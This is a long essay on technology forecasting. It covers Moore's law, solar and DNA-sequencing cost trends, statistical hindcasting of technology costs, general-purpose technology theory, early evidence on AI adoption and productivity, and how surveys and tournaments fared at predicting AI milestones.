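People who extend steep curves by intuition usually guess too low, and professional forecasters have made the same mistake. For computer chips and solar panels, people who calculated where the trend would lead and believed the result made far better predictions than those who expected it to slow soon. DNA sequencing first ran ahead of its trend and then fell behind it.

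### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore was research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components, such as transistors and resistors, a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but beyond a certain number so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip.

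According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, the earliest of which was a single transistor. The number of components on a chip had doubled about every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. He forecast about 1,000 components in 1970, each costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. The two forecasts do not quite fit together, since going from 50 components in 1965 to 1,000 in 1970 takes a little over four doublings, while going from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five years takes six.

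Five points are very little evidence for a thousandfold increase, but Moore also checked whether anything would prevent it. Manufacturers already spaced components closely enough to fit 65,000 on a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were an inch or more across. He knew of no physical barrier to making nearly every chip work. He also explained why the chips would not overheat. They are flat, so every component is close to a surface that can be cooled, and smaller components can run faster on the same power. Stine, by contrast, had only his speed curve as evidence that a faster engine would exist.

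Moore later counted nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten, so the most complex chips of 1975 had about half as many components as he had forecast. That year he changed the doubling time to two years, as the Computer History Museum notes. He thought engineers had nearly exhausted one source of the gains, cleverer layouts that wasted less space.

Doubling every year from 65,000 components in 1975 would have produced chips with about 9 quintillion by 2022, roughly 100 million times as many as the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, one of the largest chips of that year. The revised rate of doubling every two years was close to what happened. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and it took 25 doublings over 51 years to reach the H100. About six of those doublings came from making the chip larger and the rest from packing components more densely.

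Related trends stopped sooner. Moore's argument about heat held until about 2005. After that, manufacturers could no longer raise processor speeds much without overheating the chip. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors two decades later ran at only about 6 GHz. Chip makers now often join several pieces of silicon in one package, partly because their printing machines limit how large a single piece can be.

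Moore's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling. According to the museum, he originally wanted to interest customers in more complex Fairchild chips, and the industry later adopted his trend as a guide. The RAND panel's space forecasts also followed a schedule, but that schedule depended on government funding, while chip makers could pay for each step largely by selling the products of the previous one. Albright attributed the 80 percent success rate of computing forecasts to such steady trends.

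### Solar panels and official projections

Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculate in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of solar panels fell by a factor of 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

Most energy modellers expected solar costs to fall much more slowly than they did. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, to about a fifth of their 2010 level by 2020, while the average projection implied about three-quarters.

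Part of the problem was technical. In these models, cheaper panels lead to more construction, which makes panels cheaper still, so solar power can take over implausibly fast. Modellers prevented this by setting a minimum cost or a maximum rate of construction, and real costs repeatedly fell below the minimum. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reports a complaint by the Energy Watch Group, which favours renewable energy. The group found that solar costs in 2015 were already as low as the IEA had assumed for 2025 to 2040.

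Projections of solar installations were also too low. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA outlooks with actual installations. In each outlook, annual installations stay near their current level, and the next edition starts from a higher level and is flat again. The outlooks were scenarios based on particular policies rather than strict predictions, but private forecasts were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. The world installed about 135 GW in 2020 and more than 500 GW in 2024.

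Simply extending the growth in solar energy would have produced too high a forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated that the existing trend would bring solar to 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but its share is still only a few percent. They contrasted their projection with an IEA scenario, meant to be favourable to renewables, in which solar panels supplied 16 percent of electricity in 2050. Panels already supplied about half that share in 2025.

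By the end of 2025 the world had around 2,800 GW of solar capacity, more than of any other power source, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). But Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects new installations to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026. The research firm BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the year from 649 GW in August to 556 GW. The main cause is new rules in China that make solar producers sell their electricity at much lower market prices. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also reports an expected fall, followed by a recovery from 2027.

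The IEA now expects 632 GW of installations in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. Both figures are close to the 2025 level. Nearly flat forecasts were wrong for many years, but these may be right.

Solar PV installation costs have kept falling so far. They dropped 88 percent between 2010 and 2025, or about 13 percent a year, according to Kizhakedath (2026) in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*.

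### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing was among the most prominent technologies in 2000, when scientists announced the first draft of the human genome. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a genome of that size fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7 million in October 2007. That is a fall of about 35 percent a year.

Extending this trend to May 2022 gives a cost of about $14,000 per genome, but the actual cost was about $525. New machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once had cut the cost to under $8,000 by late 2011, far below the old trend.

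A forecaster who started later would have been much too optimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by an average of 57 percent a year from 2001 to 2013. At that rate, a genome would have cost about $6 in 2021, but it actually cost about $560. Since 2022, manufacturers have advertised genomes for $100 to $200, though these prices generally cover only chemicals and other supplies.

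### Testing extrapolation on many technologies

Three successes cannot show how often extrapolation works. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting to test extrapolation on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data.

They compared six rules, fitting each one only to data from before the forecast date. The main two were a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

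The two laws give similar forecasts because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially while their costs fell exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for solar panels that imply costs fell about 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. As long as production doubles at regular intervals, costs also fall by a constant percentage per year. If production slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly too.

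Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error was already large for short forecasts and rose by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond used a simpler model, in which the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost and μ is the drift, or average change per year. The last term, n, is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new, higher cost and does not return to the old line. To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. The variance of the error is

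σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term covers future shocks, which accumulate. The second covers error in the forecaster's estimate of the trend, which grows with every year of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Moore's forecast extended about twice as far ahead as his data went back, so under this model two-thirds of its variance would have come from not knowing the true trend.

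Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast period roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, and correcting the formula for this made it agree with the results.

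Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. For longer periods, even this mechanical method tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred.

### A forecast 20 years ahead

For solar panels in 2013, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and σ = 0.15. A forecast for 2033 works as follows:

1. The logarithm of cost should fall by 20 × 0.10 = 2, which multiplies the cost by e^(−2), or 0.135. The central forecast is 11 cents per watt.
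2. The variance is 0.15² × (20 + 20²/33) = 0.72, so the standard deviation is 0.85.
3. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the cost by 5.3. The range is 2 to 59 cents.

Correcting for runs of good and bad years widens the range to between 1 cent and $1.07. The wider range includes the 2013 price of 82 cents, although the chance of a price that high is only about 4 percent. With just five past changes, even the uncorrected range would run from less than 1 cent to about $2.

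The forecast has been roughly right so far. The same method gives 30 cents for 2023, or about 34 cents in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual figure at 26 cents.

Technologies that improve fastest tend to have the largest shocks. For DNA sequencing in 2013, the uncorrected formula gives a 95 percent range of about 2 cents to $2,400 for a genome in 2021. The actual cost fell within that range, but the range is too wide to be much help to anyone planning a laboratory. The steepest trends are therefore the hardest to extend reliably, and they are also the most likely to attract attention.

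Baumgärtner and Farmer add that a technology's total cost can follow a different trend from the costs of its parts. Since 1990, the costs of solar panels and the rest of a solar installation have both fallen by about 12 percent a year. Wind turbines have become 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the researchers expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar power would reach about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its trend continued, or $12 to $15 if slower construction also slowed the fall in costs.

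### Technologies missing from the data

These studies are not independent confirmation, because Farmer worked on all five and they rely heavily on the same database. The test behind Way and colleagues' forecasts, about 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies, comes from the earlier papers.

The database probably favours technologies that survived, as is common in hindcasting. Its compilers included whatever they could find, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative, because much of it comes from published studies of falling costs. Nagy and colleagues noted that production rarely fell much in their data, which would be surprising in a fair sample of new products.

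Farmer and Lafond's selection was even stricter. The 13 technologies they removed included American nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. They chose which technologies to keep by looking at each complete record, which no forecaster could have done at the time. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The studies therefore show that improving technologies tend to keep improving, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a newly prominent technology will start to improve.

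Lafond and colleagues also assumed in their tests of Wright's law that the forecaster knew future production. Production can be harder to predict than cost, as the history of solar installations shows.

### Four differences between trends that held and trends that stalled

The table compares these three technologies with the human speed record and nuclear capacity, whose growth fell far short of forecasts.

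| | Distance to a physical limit | Cost as performance rose | Demand as cost fell | Size of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Enormous | Fell | Grew fast | Billions of chips |
| Solar panels | Short for efficiency, long for cost | Fell | Grew fast, with subsidies | Billions of panels |
| DNA sequencing | Long | Fell | Grew fast | Millions of fragments per run |
| Human speed record | Short for chemical rockets | Rose steeply | Cost did not fall | A few spacecraft |
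| Nuclear capacity | Long | Rose in many countries | Cost did not fall | Hundreds of reactors |

Forecasters could have estimated in advance how far a technology was from a physical limit. Moore's components were about 50 micrometres apart, some 90,000 times the spacing of silicon's repeating atomic pattern. Density could therefore rise several billionfold before components reached that scale. Rocket engineers in 1961 could calculate that chemical fuels would add little more speed. Farmer and Lafond make a similar point about coal power stations, which turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity. Even a spectacular improvement would only double that, a gain that solar panels match in about seven and a half years.

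But a physical limit is useful only if it applies to the quantity being forecast. Physicists calculated in 1961 that an ordinary solar cell can convert at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. A forecaster who considered only this limit would have expected panels to improve a few times over and missed most of the fall in cost, which came from cheaper manufacturing. Being far from a physical limit also doesn't guarantee progress. Utilities could have built more reactors without reaching any physical limit, but they didn't.

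It takes some years to see whether a technology's cost falls as its performance rises. Moore had early evidence that this was happening. Nuclear forecasters had little evidence in 1967, when few large reactors had been completed, but by 1974 the AEC was already reporting higher construction costs. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs nevertheless stayed too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

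Demand is harder to foresee. It matters because when buyers respond to lower prices by spending more in total, that spending pays for further improvement. Lafond and colleagues' figures imply that spending on solar panels grew by about 21 percent a year while prices fell by 11 percent, and that spending on computer memory chips grew by about 20 percent a year while prices fell by 36 percent. American milk also became cheaper, by 2 percent a year, but people bought so little more of it that total spending fell. A forecaster can measure this response while it lasts but cannot easily tell when buyers will have enough. Solar power may be approaching that point in some markets, where grid operators increasingly have to switch off panels at sunny times.

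Forecasters can see from the start how large a technology's units are. Manufacturers can redesign a small product often and learn from each version, whereas each reactor took years to build. But small units are neither sufficient nor necessary for costs to fall quickly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of mass-produced gas cookers fell by only 1 percent a year, while ammonia and ethylene, which are made in large chemical plants, became 6 to 7 percent cheaper each year.

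A careful forecaster in 1965 could therefore have distinguished chips from crewed rockets by their physical limits and the size of their units. Distinguishing chips from reactors would have been harder before reactor construction costs rose. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of poor forecasts in MIT's Technology Review, similarly suggests watching how a technology becomes economically feasible as well as the science behind it. The four points still need a proper test, because it is easy to find differences between five cases whose outcomes are already clear. A fairer test would score many technologies, including those that failed too early to enter the database, on all four points using only information from the time.

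## General-purpose technology theory and its measurements

Falling costs can keep a trend going for decades without changing much outside one industry. Economists who study general-purpose technologies have tried to explain why a few technologies change most of the economy. If they are right, a forecaster may be justified in devoting a third of a book to one technology. But the theory helps forecasters only if they can recognise such a technology early.

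### How invention spreads between industries

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in a 1995 article. Their three criteria are wide use, continued improvement, and further invention in the industries that use the technology. The last two reinforce each other. When a chip maker sells a better chip, carmakers and hearing-aid makers get more out of their own research, so they do more of it. Their new products increase the demand for chips, which gives the chip maker a reason to improve its chips again.

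Suppose a better chip costs $50 million to develop, and each industry that has built products around chips would pay $10 million for it. The chip maker would lose $20 million with three such industries and make $30 million with eight. A carmaker deciding whether to put chips in its cars has no reason to consider that its purchases would help fund a chip that seven other industries want. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that the makers and users of a general-purpose technology both tend to invest too little.

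A technology can be important without working in this way. A nuclear power station supplies the same electricity as a coal-fired one, so a factory owner can't invent anything new with that electricity unless it is much cheaper.

### Why electric factories took decades

In the late 1980s, economists could not explain why productivity was growing slowly while companies were buying so many computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He developed the comparison in a better-known 1990 article.

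Electric motors began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But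 it did not pay to replace a steam-powered factory that still worked.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. For about three decades before that, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. In the 1920s this measure of productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year, and its growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

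David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to higher wages as well as electricity. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just as electric motors made it easier. Attributing the whole surge to electricity would exaggerate its effect.

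### Measuring spread and improvement

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, measured how well electricity and information technology met the three criteria in the United States. They dated the start of each era to the year when the technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry. Electricity reached 1 percent of horsepower in 1894, and computers and software reached 1 percent of the capital stock in 1971. The two thresholds are only roughly comparable because they use different measures.

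Electricity spread more evenly across industries than computers did. By 1929 it had reached nearly 70 percent of homes, and adoption in factories was levelling off. Some industries bought computers early, but others made little use of them until after 1985.

Judging by prices, computers improved much faster than electricity. Electricity became about ten times cheaper relative to consumer prices over the twentieth century, or roughly 2 percent a year. Computers of a given quality became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades, or roughly 21 percent a year. As Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge, the price of a kilowatt-hour leaves out improvements in motors and appliances, but that omission could hardly explain such a large gap.

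To measure invention, they counted patents per person, which surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977. This count shows that people were inventing more, but not that electricity or computers caused the increase.

### Patent generality

Economists use citations to trace the influence of a particular invention. Each patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, so an invention that is useful in many fields should receive citations from many fields. Its generality is

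1 − Σs²

where s is each field's share of the later citations. A score of 0 means that every citation came from the same field, and scores close to 1 mean that the citations came from many. Here are two invented patents with ten citations each:

| Field of the citing patents | Patent A | Patent B |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 4 | 9 |
| Chemical | 3 | 1 |
| Mechanical | 2 | 0 |
| Medical | 1 | 0 |
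| Sum of squared shares | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Generality | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The score depends on how the patent office divides technology into fields. If the office split the electrical field in two, and two of patent A's four electrical citations fell in each half, A's generality would rise to 0.78 even though the invention had not changed.

The formula also gives low scores to patents with few citations. In *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (2004), Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying the score by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. Patent A's score becomes 0.78. But a patent with just two citations, from different fields, goes from 0.5 to the maximum of 1, so scores for recent patents, which have few citations, remain unreliable. Patents receive a little over half of their citations within six years of the application, and Hall and Trajtenberg suspected that citations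 to patents on general-purpose technologies take longer to accumulate.

"Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data" (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) searched almost three million American patents from 1967 to 1999 and examined the 780 most cited. The patents that stood out on several measures mostly concerned computing and communications, especially internet transactions and object-oriented programming. This is encouraging for the method, although the internet's importance was already clear by 2004 without patent data.

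Electricity itself did badly on a similar test. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s, using citations from patents granted decades later. The electrical patents were less general than the theory predicted, and Moser and Nicholas rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, questions whether such late citations can show what people did with an invention at the time. An engineer in 1980 had little reason to cite a 1920s motor that everyone took for granted. Petralia instead used patents from 1860 to 1930 and found that electrical technology met all three criteria. Incomes and wages also rose in the counties where electrical invention spread. The disagreement suggests that patent measures depend too much on their design to settle a doubtful case,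 since they can exclude even electricity, the theory's standard example.

### Electricity, nuclear power, aerospace and computing in their own day

The next table applies the criteria using only what a well-informed forecaster could have known. The entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Where people used it | Cost trend | Invention in the industries using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1900 | Lighting, streetcars, telegraphs, telephones and metal refining, but few factories | Falling, with patchy records | Extensive |
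| Nuclear power, 1967 | Mainly power stations and warships | Unclear, with few large plants finished | Limited, mostly medical and industrial uses of isotopes |
| Aerospace, 1967 | Airlines, armed forces and communications satellites | Falling for air travel, but spaceflight very expensive | Some, much of it paid for by governments |
| Computing, 1967 | Banks, insurers, airlines, laboratories and armed forces | Falling fast | Extensive and growing |

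On this evidence, computing and electricity correctly rank above nuclear power and spaceflight. The forecaster would have had to rely on costs and inventions, though, because the measure of spread gives the wrong answer. Nuclear power supplied about 1.4 percent of American electricity in 1970. The grid mixes power from all kinds of stations, so the typical industry got roughly that share of its electricity from nuclear power. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1 percent rule, nuclear power would have qualified slightly before computing.

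Patent figures from the time would also have misled people. According to Petralia's data, electrical inventions fell from 6.5 percent of American patents in 1890 to 5.3 percent in 1900. An observer could have concluded that the electrical boom was ending, but the share rose to 9.6 percent by 1930.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster counts actual uses or promised ones. In 1955 supporters of nuclear power could list aircraft, vacuum cleaners, and harbours dug with nuclear explosives. On paper, this range was as broad as electricity's in 1900. Counting only uses that private customers were paying for would have removed most of that list, along with the lunar bases. But governments also paid for much of the work on computers in the early 1950s, so the same rule might have excluded computing.

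Aviation is hard to classify. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar included the aeroplane in their 2005 list of 24 general-purpose technologies. But in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, spaceflight looks more like an industry that uses a general-purpose technology than like a general-purpose technology itself. The space programme was an important early customer for computer chips, which it used in Apollo's guidance computer.

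The theory might therefore have helped a careful forecaster in 1967, but would have been little use in 1955. This exercise also unfairly favors the theory, because economists developed it in the 1990s with electricity and computing as their main examples.

### Is the concept too loose?

Most technologies have the three characteristics to some degree, so Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that a general-purpose technology "cannot differ qualitatively" from other technologies. Economists have applied the label to lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

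One reply is that a difference of degree can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many uses a technology needs to count as general-purpose, but computers plainly have more than ultrasonic dishwashers. David and Wright suggest treating some of the smaller candidates as branches of larger ones. That would shorten the list, but someone would still have to decide which technologies are branches.

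A more damaging objection comes from productivity data. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity. David and Wright's account offers an answer, since they attribute the American surge partly to wages, labour markets and new ways of organising work, which differed between countries. But this makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because someone who knew in 1910 that electricity was a general-purpose technology would also have needed to know how each country's labour market would develop to predict its effect on productivity.

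The theory is also hard to refute while a technology is young. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, companies first spend money on adapting to the new technology, and productivity grows slowly or even falls before faster growth begins. Poor productivity figures therefore fit both a general-purpose technology in its first phase and a disappointing technology.

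Economists have used this pattern to forecast growth. In 2005 Jovanovic and Rousseau repeated their earlier argument that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s. American productivity growth sped up for about ten years from 1995, but from 2007 to 2019 it averaged about 1.5 percent a year, little more than half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. The forecast period has more than two decades left, but so far their forecast, based on the comparison with electricity, has been too high.

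### AI measured against the criteria

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, estimated how widely people could use language models. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time needed for each task in American jobs without reducing quality. For about 80 percent of workers, at least a tenth of their tasks met this test, and for about 19 percent, at least half did.

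Models alone could speed up about 15 percent of tasks, but the estimate rose to around half when it included software that others might build around them. That gap roughly measures the further invention that the theory emphasises. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they concerned the models of early 2023 and measured potential rather than actual use.

Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements to compare machine learning with about twenty other emerging technologies. They looked for technologies that employers in many industries wanted, especially for research jobs, and concluded in 2023 that machine learning and related data skills were the most likely to be general-purpose. Their method has an important advantage over most historical studies, because they assessed a set of candidates before knowing which would succeed. But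 news coverage may have led some employers to add fashionable terms to their advertisements.

Patent studies give less consistent results. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four ways of identifying AI patents, each of which classifies between 3 and 17 percent of all American patents as AI. The four agree on only 1.36 percent. The narrowest definition, based on recent AI keywords, shows the fastest growth and the greatest generality, so how general-purpose AI looks depends on the definition a researcher chooses. The data also end in 2019, before most people had used a language model.

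The case for improvement is stronger. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That is a decline of roughly 95 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for computers in Jovanovic and Rousseau's data. The AI figure covers less than two years and a fixed level of quality, and many users have switched to better models that cost more.

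### Adoption and productivity in 2025

AI also spread quickly, but most people used it for only a small part of their work. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. This was well above the share using personal computers or the internet at a similar stage. Workers used it for about 6 percent of their working hours. The US Census Bureau found that only about 9 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025. The Census figure is lower partly because many employees used AI on their own initiative, and because the bureau counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each.

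Bick and colleagues used workers' own reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI might have raised American productivity by up to 1.3 percent in total since late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

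American labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s. AI may have contributed, but productivity growth often changes this much for other reasons, and two years are too few to separate AI's effect from the others.

Baily and Kane (2026) conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and expect it to raise productivity growth. They also think it may be an invention in the method of invention, one that makes research more efficient. Such inventions can have lasting effects even if few industries use them directly. Hybrid corn was an early example, because it gave breeders a method for developing varieties suited to different places.

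### Research and the bottleneck in testing

Scientists have adopted AI faster than most other workers, so research is a good place to look for this effect. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They mainly used language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields.

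Scientists who saved time with AI saved almost seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But 89 percent of them spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Peter Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

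About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about a quarter had a smaller one. These are the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

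The bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 40 weeks of reading, planning and analysis and 60 weeks of experiments. If AI halves the first part, the project takes 80 weeks, so a laboratory can finish 25 percent more projects. Even if AI eliminated the first part, the gain would be only 67 percent. To do better, the laboratory would have to speed up its experiments or run more of them at once.

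In *Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists' use of ChatGPT was similarly concentrated in desk work at the start and end of research. They analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. They also often asked it to propose what to investigate, which could add to the experiments waiting to be run.

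The effect differs between fields. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, and AI has already produced important results there. Biologists have to make a protein and try it in a living system to test a prediction about what it does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

This resembles the first stage of factory electrification, when owners attached new motors to old shafts. Laboratories might gain much more from AI once they have rebuilt their equipment and procedures around it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle mostly some chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and some of it will stay slow even in a well-designed laboratory, because researchers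 have to wait for animals to grow or diseases to develop.

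## AI forecasts of the 2010s and 2020s compared with results

How much AI can speed up research depends on how capable it becomes, which people have been forecasting since the 1950s. The early forecasts are remembered as too bold. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

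By the 2010s some specialists had become cautious in their forecasts. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that computers would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. This evidence is anecdotal, but researchers have since collected many forecasts that can be checked.

### Surveys, tournaments and expert panels

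Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the first survey and about 2060 in the second. In the third, which had almost 3,000 participants, it was 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers may have been responding to its abilities, its publicity or both.

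The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more. In 2023 the researchers gave 2116 as the date for an even chance of automating every occupation, much later than their date for a machine that beats people at every task, although such a machine should be able to do every job. Answers this inconsistent are weak evidence about the date, but the surveys also covered narrower milestones.

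In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In December 2025 a system from the company Axiom solved all 12 of that year's problems, some after the time limit. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Robots could fold laundry in 2025, but more slowly than people.

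Milestones like these can mislead because a forecast of 2050 can be proved too late by 2026, if the milestone has already been reached, but can't be proved too early until after 2050. Questions about a fixed, nearby date are fairer because the forecast can soon be proved wrong in either direction.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. AI's best score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, was then about 7 percent. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 percent, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent, close to the 52 percent they had expected in 2025. They also underestimated the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, predicting 57.1 percent against a result of 67.5 percent. However, they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would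 resist deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, it reported how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

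| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9% | 21% |
| Score on MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20% | 44% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups of forecasters were too cautious, though the AI experts were less so. Wise, by contrast, found that subject expertise made no difference in American predictions from 1890 to 1940. Tournament participants also overestimated progress in climate technologies such as green hydrogen, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their low AI forecasts.

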